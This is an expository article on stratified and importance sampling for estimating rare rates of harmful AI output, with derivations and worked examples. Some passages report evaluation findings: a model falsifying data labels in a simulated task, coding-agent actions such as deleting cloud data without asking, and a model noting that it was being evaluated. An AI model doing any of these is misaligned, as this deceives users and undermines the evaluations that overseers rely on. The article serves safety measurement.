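# Quantile-stratified importance sampling for estimating rare harmful-output rates in AI evaluations

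## What is being estimated, and why counting failures is expensive

Quantile-stratified importance sampling is a method for estimating how often an AI system produces harmful outputs when such outputs are rare. The evaluator first gives every prompt a score that takes little compute, such as the output of a small classifier, and that should rise with the chance of harm. The evaluator then divides the prompts into groups, called strata, at chosen quantiles of the score, such as the 90th and 99th percentiles. The evaluator tests a random selection of prompts from each stratum, taking many more from the high-scoring strata than their share of real traffic. Reweighting the results then corrects for this oversampling, so the estimate describes real traffic.

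Rare failures matter because usage is so large. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) cites reported ChatGPT traffic of more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure that occurs in one of every 100,000 messages would happen more than 25,000 times a day, but a test of a few thousand messages would most likely not include one.

### The target rate

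The deployment distribution, D, is the distribution of prompts the system receives in real use. A prompt here means all the input the model receives before it answers, so in a long chat it is the whole conversation so far. The target rate, p, is the probability that a prompt drawn from D leads to an output judged harmful.

Chance enters in two places. A prompt x arrives at random from D, and the model then samples its output at random, so that the same prompt can get a safe answer on Monday and a harmful one on Tuesday. Write r(x) for the probability that the output on prompt x is harmful, and let Y equal 1 if a given output is harmful and 0 if not. Then

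$$p = \mathbb{E}[Y] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[\,r(x)\,].$$

Researchers often study only one source of chance. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, an essay from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, sets out to estimate $\mathbb{P}_{x \sim D}(C(M(x)))$, where M(x) is the action a system suggests for input x and C is a detector that flags catastrophes. M is a fixed function, so all the chance lies in the input. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2026) instead hold the query fixed and ask how likely the model is to produce a harmful answer to it. When they sampled repeatedly, models that had looked safe eventually produced at least one harmful output on significantly more queries than a single sample had shown.

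That finding might seem to condemn any test that takes one output per prompt. It does condemn such a test as a measure of r(x) for a particular prompt, which needs methods of its own. For p, one output per prompt is enough, because Y has the right expectation whichever way the chance divides. Suppose p is 1 in 5,000. Perhaps one prompt in 5,000 always produces harm, or perhaps every prompt produces harm once in 5,000 tries. An evaluator who draws a fresh prompt each time and samples one output cannot tell these two worlds apart, and the estimate of p is equally good in both. (A score helps only in the first world, since in the second there are no dangerous prompts for it to pick out.)

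In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI estimates rates of this kind. They sampled user turns uniformly from de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and cut each conversation off after the user's message. An unreleased model then wrote the next reply, which they graded for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they applied the same graders to real traffic, where GPT-5.4 produced disallowed self-harm content in 3.7 of every 100,000 turns, extremist content in 4.6 and harassment in 63.4.

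Many published failure rates do not estimate p. For instance, OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. A model can do badly on such a set and still have a very small p.

### Judge, score, pool and labelled sample

The judge is the procedure, human or model, that decides whether an output is harmful. Judging outputs and running the system to generate them are the expensive parts of the test. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking at high reasoning effort as the judge, with a separate grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour. They note that their rates refer to the outputs of these fixed procedures, which may be imperfect. Likewise, p is the rate of outputs that the chosen judge would call harmful, so a different judge would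 give a different p.

The score is a number s(x) that the evaluator can compute for every prompt without running the system under test. The evaluator uses it to sort the prompts, so it doesn't have to be a probability, and it can be wrong about most individual prompts.

An evaluator doesn't have D itself, only a pool of N deployment prompts, typically from logs. The evaluator can score every prompt in the pool, but runs and judges only n of them, called the labelled sample, and n is usually far smaller than N. We assume the pool is so large that the share of its prompts in any range of scores equals the share in D. In a smaller pool, these shares can differ, which adds another source of error.

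### An example with three strata

Suppose an evaluator scores an assistant's prompts and divides them into three strata at the 90th and 99th percentiles of the score. The stratum weight $W_h$ is the share of deployment prompts in stratum $h$, and the stratum rate $p_h$ is the harmful-output rate among those prompts. The rates in this example are invented, and the evaluator does not know them.

| Stratum | Weight $W_h$ | Rate $p_h$ | Contribution $W_h p_h$ | Share of all harm | Expected failures in 10,000 random draws |
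|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 90% of scores | 0.90 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.000009 | 4% | 0.09 |
| Next 9% | 0.09 | 2 in 10,000 | 0.000018 | 8% | 0.18 |
| Top 1% | 0.01 | 2 in 100 | 0.000200 | 88% | 2.00 |
| All prompts | 1.00 | | 0.000227 | 100% | 2.27 |

The target rate is the sum of the contributions, p = 0.000227, or about 1 in 4,400. The 1% of traffic that the score ranks highest accounts for 88% of the harm, although the score is a poor predictor in one sense, since 98% of the prompts in that 1% lead to no harm.

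### The price of simple random sampling

The obvious approach is simple random sampling, which ignores the score. The evaluator draws n prompts independently from D, samples one output for each, counts the K failures and reports $\hat p = K/n$.

Its variance takes two steps to derive. Y is 0 or 1, so $Y^2 = Y$ and

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}[Y^2] - \mathbb{E}[Y]^2 = p - p^2 = p(1-p).$$

Averaging n independent draws divides the variance by n, which gives

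$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

For small p this variance is tiny in absolute terms, which is no comfort, because an error of 0.0001 is trivial when p is 0.3 and enormous when p is 0.000227. The useful measure is the relative error, the standard deviation of the estimate divided by p:

$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

The product np is the expected number of failures in the sample, so the relative precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on how many failures the evaluator sees. A hundred failures give a relative error of about 10%, whether they came from a thousand tests or a hundred million.

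In the three-stratum example, 10,000 random draws yield 2.27 failures on average, and the relative error is $1/\sqrt{2.27}$, about 66%. About one evaluation in ten would find no failures, and about one in twelve would find five or more, giving an estimate more than double the true rate. Reducing the relative error to 10% would take about 440,000 draws. If each draw cost ten cents to run and judge, the total would be 44,000 dollars for one kind of harm in one version of one model.

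In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) state that the number of labelled runs needed for a fixed relative precision is inversely proportional to the failure rate. A developer who cuts a model's failure rate tenfold therefore needs ten times as many labelled runs to measure it equally well. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* suggests on the order of a million samples for an event with a rate of 1 in 100,000. That many samples would yield about ten failures, so the estimate would still be rough, with a relative error of about 32%.

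Comparing two models is harder than measuring one. Suppose a new version halves the rate in the example. If each model gets n draws, the difference between the two estimates has expectation p/2 and variance of about 1.5p/n. The expected difference reaches two standard errors only when n is 24/p, or about 106,000 draws per model. With 10,000 draws each, the evaluator would expect about two failures from the old version and one from the new, which is too few to tell whether the rate changed.

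### When the count is small or zero

A sample with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate, though the rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent draws is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-np}$ when p is small. Setting this equal to 5% gives np = ln 20, or 2.996. Any rate above about 3/n would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 3/n is a 95% upper limit on p. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

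Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, use the same arithmetic to describe how rare a failure a test can detect. They had OpenAI models answer about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats, and note that a sample of that size has a 95% chance of catching a failure at least once if its true rate is about 0.003%. In the three-stratum example, 10,000 results with no failures would let the evaluator claim only that p is below 0.0003, or 1 in 3,300.

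The system card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, contains several counts of this size. In one test, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and a monitor graded the severity of any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, a rate of 0.063%, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. By the formula above, the relative error on Astra's rate is about 17%. The gap of 39 flags is nearly four standard errors if we treat the two counts as independent, which is good evidence that the rate fell, though the size of the fall is less certain.

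Neither model received a flag at severity 4, the card's level for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the rate of such flags is 3/54,218, or about 1 in 18,000 tasks. That bound is useful for minor harms but weak for catastrophic ones, and it applies only to tasks like those in the replay. OpenAI treats the simulation more as a guide to risk inside the company than to risk among outside users, whose traffic differs.

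The same card reports a test by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that repeated one simulated research task. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 baseline runs and in none of 20,000 control runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. The control result puts an upper bound of about 1 in 6,700 on the rate in that condition. Because every run used the same scenario, nearly all the randomness came from the model's output. More runs would make the estimate of r(x) for that scenario more precise but would add no information about the other prompts in D. Astra also often remarked in its reasoning that it was being evaluated, so Apollo did not regard the low rates as substantial evidence about the model's alignment, and no sample size can remove that reservation.

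Upper limits also fail to rank models, as Reichherzer and colleagues found after fine-tuning a small open model to compare secret tokens safely. Two thousand runs of each model, original and fine-tuned, typically produced no failures, so both had the same upper limit and the evaluators could not tell whether the fine-tuning had helped. They needed a few hundred thousand runs in total to show that it had.

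Some evaluators need a point estimate even when the count is zero, for example to compute the ratio of two rates. Williams and colleagues use $(K + \tfrac{1}{2})/(N + 1)$, where N is their sample size, which in effect adds half a failure. With 10,000 draws and no failures, this gives 0.00005, less than a quarter of the true rate in the example. This estimate keeps the ratio finite but should not be treated as an accurate measure of the failure rate.

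In their own test for new kinds of misbehaviour, they assume that their audit is certain to notice a new kind only if it appears at least ten times, and they allow for up to ten new kinds at once. With about 700,000 sampled turns, the lowest rate they could promise to detect was 0.00286%, or 20 expected occurrences, which is nearly seven times the rate the rule of three would give. They say that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not show up in a simulation of 1 million. For future versions, they propose stratified sampling that makes misbehaviour more likely to appear, followed by a correction for the resulting bias.

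### Stratification and importance sampling

The failure rate in a deliberately skewed sample must be corrected to estimate p. If an evaluator in the three-stratum example took half of all draws from the top 1% of scores, about 1% of the tests would fail, more than forty times the target rate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability. Two standard estimators make the correction.

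In stratified sampling, the evaluator fixes in advance a number of draws $n_h$ for each stratum, draws that many prompts at random from within it, and computes the share of failures $\hat p_h$. The estimate weights each share by the stratum's place in real traffic:

$$\hat p_{\text{strat}} = \sum_h W_h\, \hat p_h .$$

It is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the evaluation equals p:

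1. Draws within stratum h follow D restricted to that stratum, so $\mathbb{E}[\hat p_h] = p_h$.
2. Hence $\mathbb{E}[\hat p_{\text{strat}}] = \sum_h W_h p_h = p$, by the law of total probability.

The proof does not use the numbers $n_h$. The evaluator can divide the draws in any way that gives every stratum at least one, and the choice affects only the variance.

Importance sampling works without strata. The evaluator draws prompts from some other distribution q, called the proposal, and multiplies each result by an importance weight, $w(x) = D(x)/q(x)$, the probability of the prompt in deployment divided by its probability under the proposal:

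$$\hat p_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\, Y_i .$$

A prompt that the proposal makes fifty times more common than it is in deployment counts for one fiftieth. The proof is again short:

1. For a single draw, $\mathbb{E}_q[w(x)Y] = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{D(x)}{q(x)}\,r(x)$.
2. The q(x) cancels, which leaves $\sum_x D(x)\,r(x) = p$.

The cancellation works only if q(x) is above zero for every prompt that can occur in deployment and lead to harm. If the proposal in the example skipped the bottom 90% of scores, the estimate would miss a contribution of 0.000009 and be 4% too low on average, and the error would not be detectable from the sample. The same technique applies to outputs. Angell and colleagues draw answers from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and reweight them to match the original model's distribution.

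The two estimators are close relatives. Written as a single sum over all n draws, the stratified estimate is

$$\hat p_{\text{strat}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{W_{h(i)}}{n_{h(i)}/n}\, Y_i ,$$

where h(i) is the stratum of draw i. This has the form of importance sampling, with a weight equal to the stratum's share of deployment divided by its share of the draws. If the top 1% of scores receives 5,000 of 10,000 draws, each failure there has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. The evaluator expects 100 such failures, and together they contribute 100 × 0.02/10,000 = 0.0002, exactly the figure in the table.

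Stratifying also removes the need to know D(x), the probability that a particular prompt turns up in deployment. Importance sampling in its general form requires D(x), but nobody can calculate it for a paragraph typed by a real user. When an evaluator draws at random within a stratum, the probability of each prompt in that stratum differs from its deployment probability by the same factor. D(x) therefore cancels from the weight, leaving $W_h$, which the evaluator can get by counting scores.

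## How quantile-stratified sampling works when the distribution is known

Quantile stratification is easiest to follow when the evaluator knows the distribution exactly. O'Neill studies that case in *One-dimensional quantile-stratified sampling and its application in statistical simulations* (2025, revised August 2026). He estimates the average of a function H over a distribution on the number line, given the distribution's density f and quantile function Q. There are no prompts or judge in this setting. The quantile function turns a percentile into a value, so 90% of the distribution lies below Q(0.9).

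### One draw from each block

The method has four steps:

1. Cut the interval from 0 to 1 into n equal pieces. Through Q, these correspond to n blocks of values, each with probability 1/n.
2. Put the block numbers 1 to n in random order and call them $S_1, \dots, S_n$.
3. For each i, draw $U_i$ uniformly between $(S_i - 1)/n$ and $S_i/n$.
4. Set $X_i = Q(U_i)$ and report the average

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(X_i).$$

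Suppose n is 4 and the distribution is the exponential with mean 1, a common model of waiting times. Let H(x) = x, so that the target is the mean itself. The quantile function is Q(u) = −ln(1 − u), and the blocks meet at 0.288, 0.693 and 1.386. One run might go like this:

| Draw | Block $S_i$ | Range of $U_i$ | $U_i$ | $X_i = Q(U_i)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.799 |
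| 2 | 1 | 0.00 to 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.105 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.75 to 1.00 | 0.90 | 2.303 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.511 |

The average is 0.929, and the true mean is 1. Over many runs, this estimate has a standard deviation of 0.26, compared with 0.50 for the average of four independent draws. Four independent draws leave at least one of the four blocks empty 91% of the time, and they miss the top block, which holds the largest values, 32% of the time.

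The top block, which runs from 1.386 to infinity, accounts for 94% of the variance of the stratified estimate.

### Drawing without replacement

O'Neill explains the method by comparing it with drawing numbered balls from an urn. If the evaluator puts each ball back, the block numbers are independent and so are the values X, so the result is an ordinary independent sample. If the balls stay out, each block comes up exactly once, which gives the quantile-stratified sample.

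In both versions, any single draw is equally likely to come from any block, so each $X_i$ on its own follows the original distribution and the estimate is unbiased. The difference is in how the draws relate to one another. After a draw from a high block, the next is slightly more likely to come from a low one.

To get the size of this effect, O'Neill starts from a standard fact about drawing the numbers 1 to n without replacement: any two of them have covariance −(n + 1)/12. Given its block, $U_i$ has mean $(S_i - \tfrac{1}{2})/n$, so the covariance of two of the U's is −(n + 1)/(12n²). Each U is uniform between 0 and 1 and has variance 1/12. Dividing gives

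$$\mathrm{Corr}(U_i, U_j) = -\frac{n+1}{n^2}.$$

With four draws the correlation is −0.31, and with 100 it is only −0.01. That may look too weak to matter, but a sample of 100 contains 4,950 pairs and every one of them pulls the same way. For the average of the U's,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar U) = \frac{1}{n^2}\left[\frac{n}{12} - n(n-1)\,\frac{n+1}{12n^2}\right] = \frac{1}{12n^3}.$$

An independent sample has variance 1/(12n), n² times that of the stratified sample. At n = 100, the tiny correlation between stratified draws removes all but one ten-thousandth of the variance.

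A quantile-stratified sample also follows the shape of the distribution more closely than an independent sample does. With 99 values, the percentile of the sample median has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, compared with about 5 in an independent sample. The gaps between neighbouring values are also more regular, so O'Neill warns against using the method wherever the natural variation in those gaps matters.

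### Layers

O'Neill also defines an intermediate method, which he calls layered quantile-stratified sampling. The evaluator splits the n draws into K layers of sizes $n_1, \dots, n_K$, takes a separate quantile-stratified sample for each layer, and shuffles the results together. A single layer gives the pure method, and n layers of one draw each give an independent sample. The correlation between two of the U's becomes

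$$-\frac{n - \sum_k 1/n_k}{n(n-1)}.$$

His example has 30 draws in layers of 18, 9 and 3. Layering barely changes the correlation, which is −0.0339 compared with −0.0344 for the pure method, but it multiplies the variance of the average U by 15. Because the layers are independent, this variance is $\sum_k (1/n_k)/(12n^2)$, and the layer of three draws contributes two thirds of it. The variance is still one sixtieth of that of independent draws.

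O'Neill presents layering as a compromise for uses in which negative correlation is unwelcome, but it may matter more in practice as a way to estimate the standard error. With one draw per block, a single sample contains no information about how much H varies inside a block, so the evaluator cannot compute a standard error in the usual way. Layers of equal size solve this by providing several independent estimates. Chopin, Wang and Gerber (2025), in *Adaptive stratified Monte Carlo using decision trees*, point out that the average of repeated unbiased estimates is more accurate than any one of them, and that their spread measures the error. If the evaluator splits 100 draws into ten layers of ten, the variance of the average U is 100 times that of the pure method, but still one hundredth of that of independent draws.

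### Latin hypercube sampling

The pure method is the one-dimensional case of Latin hypercube sampling, a much older technique, as O'Neill acknowledges (he suggests also calling it "Latin line sampling"). McKay, Beckman and Conover introduced Latin hypercube sampling in *A Comparison of Three Methods for Selecting Values of Input Variables* (2000, a reprint of their 1979 paper) for computer models that take several uncertain inputs. The modeller divides the range of each input into N intervals of equal probability, draws once from each interval, and matches the draws for the different inputs at random.

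McKay and colleagues tested the methods on a program from reactor safety research that simulated the loss of pressure in a burst water pipe. The program had four uncertain inputs, and each sample consisted of 16 runs. Ordinary stratification could split each input only once, at its median, because halving all four inputs already makes 16 cells. Latin hypercube sampling split every input into 16 intervals. They repeated each method 50 times, and the Latin hypercube estimates of average pressure had roughly a quarter of the standard deviation of those from random sampling. Ordinary stratification gave a smaller improvement.

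How much the technique helps depends on how the inputs combine. In a 1987 result summarised by Drew and Homem-de-Mello, Stein split the function into a constant, a separate effect for each input, and a remainder that depends on inputs jointly. He proved that in large samples, a Latin hypercube removes the variance due to the separate effects but leaves the variance due to the remainder. *The Last Expectation* (2026), which applies the technique to valuing information before a decision, therefore recommends it for functions in which the separate effects dominate. With only one input there is no remainder, which is why the technique works so well in one dimension.

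One way to sample in several dimensions is to divide the space into rings around the peak of the density, each with probability 1/n, and draw one point from each ring. O'Neill (2026) does this in *Quantile-stratified sampling for multivariate normal simulations and other multivariate distributions*. The method stratifies only by distance from the peak, so the direction is still random.

### Why the variance can fall as n⁻³

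Write G(u) = H(Q(u)) for the value that a draw at percentile u contributes. Let $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j^2$ be the mean and variance of G within block j, and let μ and σ² be its mean and variance overall. The variance of the estimate follows in three steps:

1. Each block supplies exactly one draw, and where that draw lands within its block has no bearing on the others. So $\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_j \sigma_j^2$.
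2. The overall variance is the average variance within blocks plus the variance between block means: $\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \sigma_j^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (\mu_j - \mu)^2$.
3. Substituting the second line into the first gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n} - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_j (\mu_j - \mu)^2.$$

The first term is the variance of an independent sample, and the term subtracted from it cannot be negative. McKay and colleagues derived this formula and concluded that taking one draw from each of n equally probable strata never gives higher variance than random sampling. *Improving Efficiency*, part of a textbook on rendering computer images, reaches the same conclusion for any strata, provided the number of draws from each is proportional to its size.

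Quantile stratification never has higher variance than independent sampling, because the covariance between two values of G is $-\sum_j(\mu_j-\mu)^2/(n(n-1))$, which cannot be positive. The covariance is zero when the function has the same mean in every block, such as a wave that completes a full cycle inside each one. Stratification then has the same variance as independent sampling. O'Neill writes that for an extremely badly behaved function the correlation between draws could turn positive and make stratification worse, but this contradicts the formula.

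For a smooth function the gain is large, because the blocks shrink as n grows. Suppose the slope of G never exceeds M. A uniform draw from a block of width 1/n has variance 1/(12n²), so the variance of G within the block is at most M²/(12n²). Putting this bound into step 1 gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) \le \frac{1}{n^2}\cdot n \cdot \frac{M^2}{12n^2} = \frac{M^2}{12n^3}.$$

Averaging n draws contributes one factor of 1/n to the variance, as in any sample. The other two come from the blocks, because halving a block's width halves the range of G within it and so quarters the variance. Doubling the number of draws therefore divides the variance by eight instead of two.

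O'Neill gets the same rate from a cruder approximation. He treats G as a straight line with the slope G has at the median, and gets a variance of $G'(\tfrac{1}{2})^2/(12n^3)$. If that slope is zero, the formula gives zero variance, which is wrong unless G is constant. He relies for the rate on a 1992 theorem by Art Owen, which covers functions with a continuous and bounded first derivative.

The n⁻³ rate applies only in one dimension. Chopin and colleagues trace it to an estimator that Haber proposed in 1966, which places one random point in each of N equal cubes. In s dimensions, its typical error falls as $N^{-1/2-1/s}$, so the variance falls as N⁻³ when s is 1 but only as N⁻¹·² when s is 10. Ten dimensions also need at least 1,024 cubes. Chopin and Gerber (2022), in *Higher-order Monte Carlo through cubic stratification*, achieve faster rates for smoother functions by adding corrections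 based on numerical derivatives. For a twice-differentiable function of one variable, their estimator's variance falls as n⁻⁵.

Stratification reduces variance less when the function breaks the slope condition. If G is flat except for one jump, all the variance comes from the block that contains the jump, and the variance of the estimate falls only as n⁻². The exponential example has the same rate, but because its quantile function rises without limit as u approaches 1, which makes its slope unbounded. However many blocks the evaluator makes, the top one extends to infinity and has a variance of exactly 1. In large samples, the variance of the estimate is about 1.08/n², which is much smaller than the 1/n of independent draws but falls much more slowly than n⁻³.

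### Blocks from a proposal

In what O'Neill calls quantile-stratified importance sampling, the draws come from a proposal density g instead of f. The blocks are quantiles of g, so each has probability 1/n under g. The estimate is the average of $w(X_i)H(X_i)$ over the n draws, where w = f/g is the importance weight.

The blocks are narrower where the proposal puts more probability. Suppose that, for the three strata in the earlier example, a proposal gives the top 1% of scores half of its probability and each of the other two strata a quarter. With n = 4, the blocks are the bottom 90% of scores, the next 9%, and two blocks of half a percent each at the top. The evaluator draws once from each block, and the importance weights are 3.6, 0.36, 0.02 and 0.02.

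In one example, O'Neill estimates the average of x ln x under the density 6x(1 − x) between 0 and 1, whose true value is −0.2917. His proposal has density 12x²(1 − x). The ratio of the two densities is 1/(2x), so each draw contributes ½ ln x. With 100 independent draws from the proposal, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.021. With one draw from each of 100 blocks, it is about 0.0018, less than a tenth as large.

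The derivation in the previous section still holds if G(u) is the weighted value at percentile u of the proposal. If H is never negative, ordinary importance sampling has its lowest variance when g is proportional to H(x)f(x). Every weighted value is then the same, so G is constant and there is no variance left for stratification to remove. A proposal close to this one helps both ordinary and stratified importance sampling.

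Quantile blocks guarantee an improvement only over independent draws from the same proposal, so a stratified estimate from a bad enough proposal could still be worse than simple random sampling from f. *Improving Efficiency* illustrates the effect of the proposal with a function that is almost zero except for a narrow spike. Compared with uniform draws, a proposal that concentrated on the spike cut the variance by a factor of about 6.7, while one that mostly avoided the spike raised it by a factor of about 5.4.

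### What the simulation found

O'Neill tested the importance-sampling version on 20 distributions over the positive numbers, five from each of four families: gamma, scaled F, scaled lognormal and Weibull. All have a single peak, with means between 1.6 and 2.9. For every ordered pair, he used one distribution as the proposal and estimated the mean of the other, the target. He ran each pair with sample sizes of 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 and both kinds of sampling, for a total of 4,000 settings. In each setting, he computed the root-mean-square error of 1,000 estimates, which measures their typical distance from the true mean.

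He then fitted a regression to the logarithm of that error, using the sample size, the ratio of the two standard deviations, a measure of how far apart the two distributions are, and the kind of sampling as inputs. The fitted error with quantile stratification was 45.3% of the error with ordinary importance sampling at n = 10 and 9.3% at n = 1,000. If the error with independent draws falls in proportion to 1/√n, ordinary importance sampling would need about 116 times as many draws to match quantile stratification at n = 1,000.

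The table sets his fitted ratios beside the exact ratios for two simple cases that need no importance weights.

| n | O'Neill's fitted ratio | Mean of an exponential distribution | Mean of a uniform distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45.3% | 33% | 10% |
| 30 | 31.0% | 19% | 3.3% |
| 100 | 20.5% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 14.1% | 6.0% | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 9.3% | 3.3% | 0.1% |

Only the uniform column matches the n⁻³ theory, under which the ratio of errors is 1/n. O'Neill's ratios follow $n^{-0.344}$. Combined with the other sample-size terms in his regression, this means the variance under quantile stratification fell only as about n⁻¹·⁶. Some shortfall was to be expected, since all 20 distributions have tails that run to infinity, so the slope of G is unbounded in many of the pairs, as with the exponential.

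All five fitted ratios come from a single coefficient, which sets how fast the two methods separate as n increases. O'Neill required the methods to agree at n = 1, where they are identical. The ratios are averages over his 400 pairs, and an individual pair can look very different. The regression explains 64.5% of the variation in log error, but a typical setting still differs from its fitted error by a factor of nearly three. O'Neill also found a curved trend and a heavy right tail in the residuals, and he cautions that the curvature may have distorted the estimated gap between the methods.

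Part of that heavy tail probably comes from the choice of pairs. When the proposal is a gamma distribution and the target is a scaled F distribution, the target has so much more probability at very large values that the weighted values have infinite variance, with or without stratification. A thousand runs cannot measure an infinite error, so the figure recorded for such a pair depends heavily on the few largest weights that happened to occur. The regression shows a sign of this problem, since a 10% larger target standard deviation is associated with an error about 62% larger when the proposal and the other inputs are held fixed.

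The variance formula guarantees that quantile stratification helps wherever the variance is finite. The simulation is weaker evidence of how much it helps, because it covers only one task, estimating the mean of a smooth single-peaked distribution. O'Neill says that its generality is limited.

### The conditions

O'Neill assumes that the evaluator knows the sampling distribution and can compute its quantile function. When that function has no convenient formula, he offers an approximation from a large simulated sample. The method also works when the distribution is not continuous and individual values have positive probability. He sets aside the problem of using strata to learn about an unknown distribution, which has a large literature.

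The remaining condition for the fast rates is that the function G is well behaved, which in the theorem O'Neill relies on means that its slope is continuous and bounded. He warns that if G has steep changes or breaks, the method may do no better than independent draws, and he advises anyone adopting it to work out the properties of their own estimator first. A score places each prompt on a line, as his method requires, but the judge's yes-or-no verdict can differ between two prompts with the same score, so it is not a smooth function of position on that line.

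## What score strata and oversampling gain for a rare yes-or-no outcome

Stratifying by score removes only the variance in verdicts that comes from differences in score. For a rare harm, that variance is usually a small part of the total, so most of the gain has to come from oversampling high scores.

### Variance between scores and within them

Let S be the score of a random deployment prompt, and let m(s) be the harmful-output rate among prompts with score exactly s. The law of total variance splits the variance of a verdict into two parts:

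$$p(1-p) = \mathrm{Var}(m(S)) + \mathbb{E}\big[m(S)(1-m(S))\big].$$

The first part is the variance between scores, and the second is the average variance among prompts that share a score. Hintz, Hofert and colleagues (2021), in *Single-Index Importance Sampling with Stratification*, use this split to analyse simulations whose result depends mainly on one number. The explained share is the first part divided by the total:

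$$R^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(m(S))}{p(1-p)}.$$

When the evaluator has strata instead of exact scores, the stratum rates $p_h$ replace m(s), and the variance between strata is $\sum_h W_h p_h^2 - p^2$. In the three-stratum example, this is 0.00000395 out of a total variance of 0.00022695, so R² is 1.7%.

That figure may look too low for a score whose top 1% contains 88% of the harm. The reason becomes clear when R² is written another way. The average of m(S)² equals p times the average of m(S) among prompts that led to harm, so

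$$R^2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m(S) \mid Y=1] - p}{1-p}.$$

For a rare harm, R² is therefore roughly the failure rate among prompts that score about the same as a typical failure. Most failures in the example come from a stratum where 2% of prompts fail, so R² is close to 2%. It cannot exceed the highest failure rate at any score.

### Equal draws from equally probable strata

Suppose the evaluator cuts the scores into n equally probable blocks and draws one prompt from each. The variance of a verdict within a block is the average of m(1 − m) there plus the variance of m across the block. Adding up the blocks gives

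$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\big[m(S)(1-m(S))\big] + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathrm{Var}_j(m),$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_j(m)$ is the variance of m within block j. If m is smooth, the second term falls as n⁻³, the rate that O'Neill relies on. The first term falls only as 1/n however narrow the blocks are, because a prompt's exact score still leaves its verdict uncertain. In large samples the variance is therefore (1 − R²) times that of simple random sampling.

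The same holds for a few strata under proportional allocation, where each stratum gets draws in proportion to its weight. In the example, this would split 10,000 draws into 9,000, 900 and 100, reducing the variance by 1.7% and the relative error from 66.4% to 65.8%.

A much sharper score would make proportional allocation more effective. Suppose the prompts with the top 0.02% of scores always produced harmful outputs and all other prompts did so at a rate of 0.000027. The target rate would still be 0.000227, but R² would be about 88%, and proportional allocation would cut the variance about 8-fold. Such a score would be close to a perfect detector, so an evaluator would hardly need to judge the top prompts.

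Cannamela, Garnier and Iooss (2008), in *Controlled Stratification for Quantile Estimation*, compared proportional sampling with oversampling. They wanted to estimate extreme outputs of a reactor safety program that took 20 minutes per run, using a fast approximate model as the score. In one test on an artificial function, they estimated the 95th percentile of the output from 200 runs. Random sampling gave estimates with a standard deviation of 0.83. Using the fast model only to adjust a random sample, which is equivalent in large samples to proportional allocation, lowered it to 0.74. Taking 50 runs from each of four strata, cut at the 50th, 90th and 95th percentiles of the fast model, lowered it to 0.38.

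### Neyman allocation

With $n_h$ draws in stratum h, the stratified estimate has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_{\text{strat}}) = \sum_h \frac{W_h^2 \sigma_h^2}{n_h}, \qquad \sigma_h^2 = p_h(1-p_h).$$

The allocation that minimises this for a fixed total n is named after Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. It follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

1. Write each $W_h\sigma_h$ as $(W_h\sigma_h/\sqrt{n_h}) \times \sqrt{n_h}$. The inequality then gives $\left(\sum_h W_h\sigma_h\right)^2 \le \left(\sum_h W_h^2\sigma_h^2/n_h\right)\left(\sum_h n_h\right)$.
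2. The last factor is n, so the variance is at least $\left(\sum_h W_h\sigma_h\right)^2/n$.
3. The two sides are equal exactly when $n_h$ is proportional to $W_h\sigma_h$.

In the example, the products $W_h\sigma_h$ are 0.00285, 0.00127 and 0.00140, so the strata get about 52%, 23% and 25% of the draws. The variance falls about 7.5-fold, so reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 59,000 draws instead of 440,000.

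If tests cost more in some strata than in others, the best number of tests to run in stratum h is proportional to $W_h\sigma_h/\sqrt{c_h}$, where $c_h$ is the cost of one test in that stratum. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) gives this formula for model evaluations.

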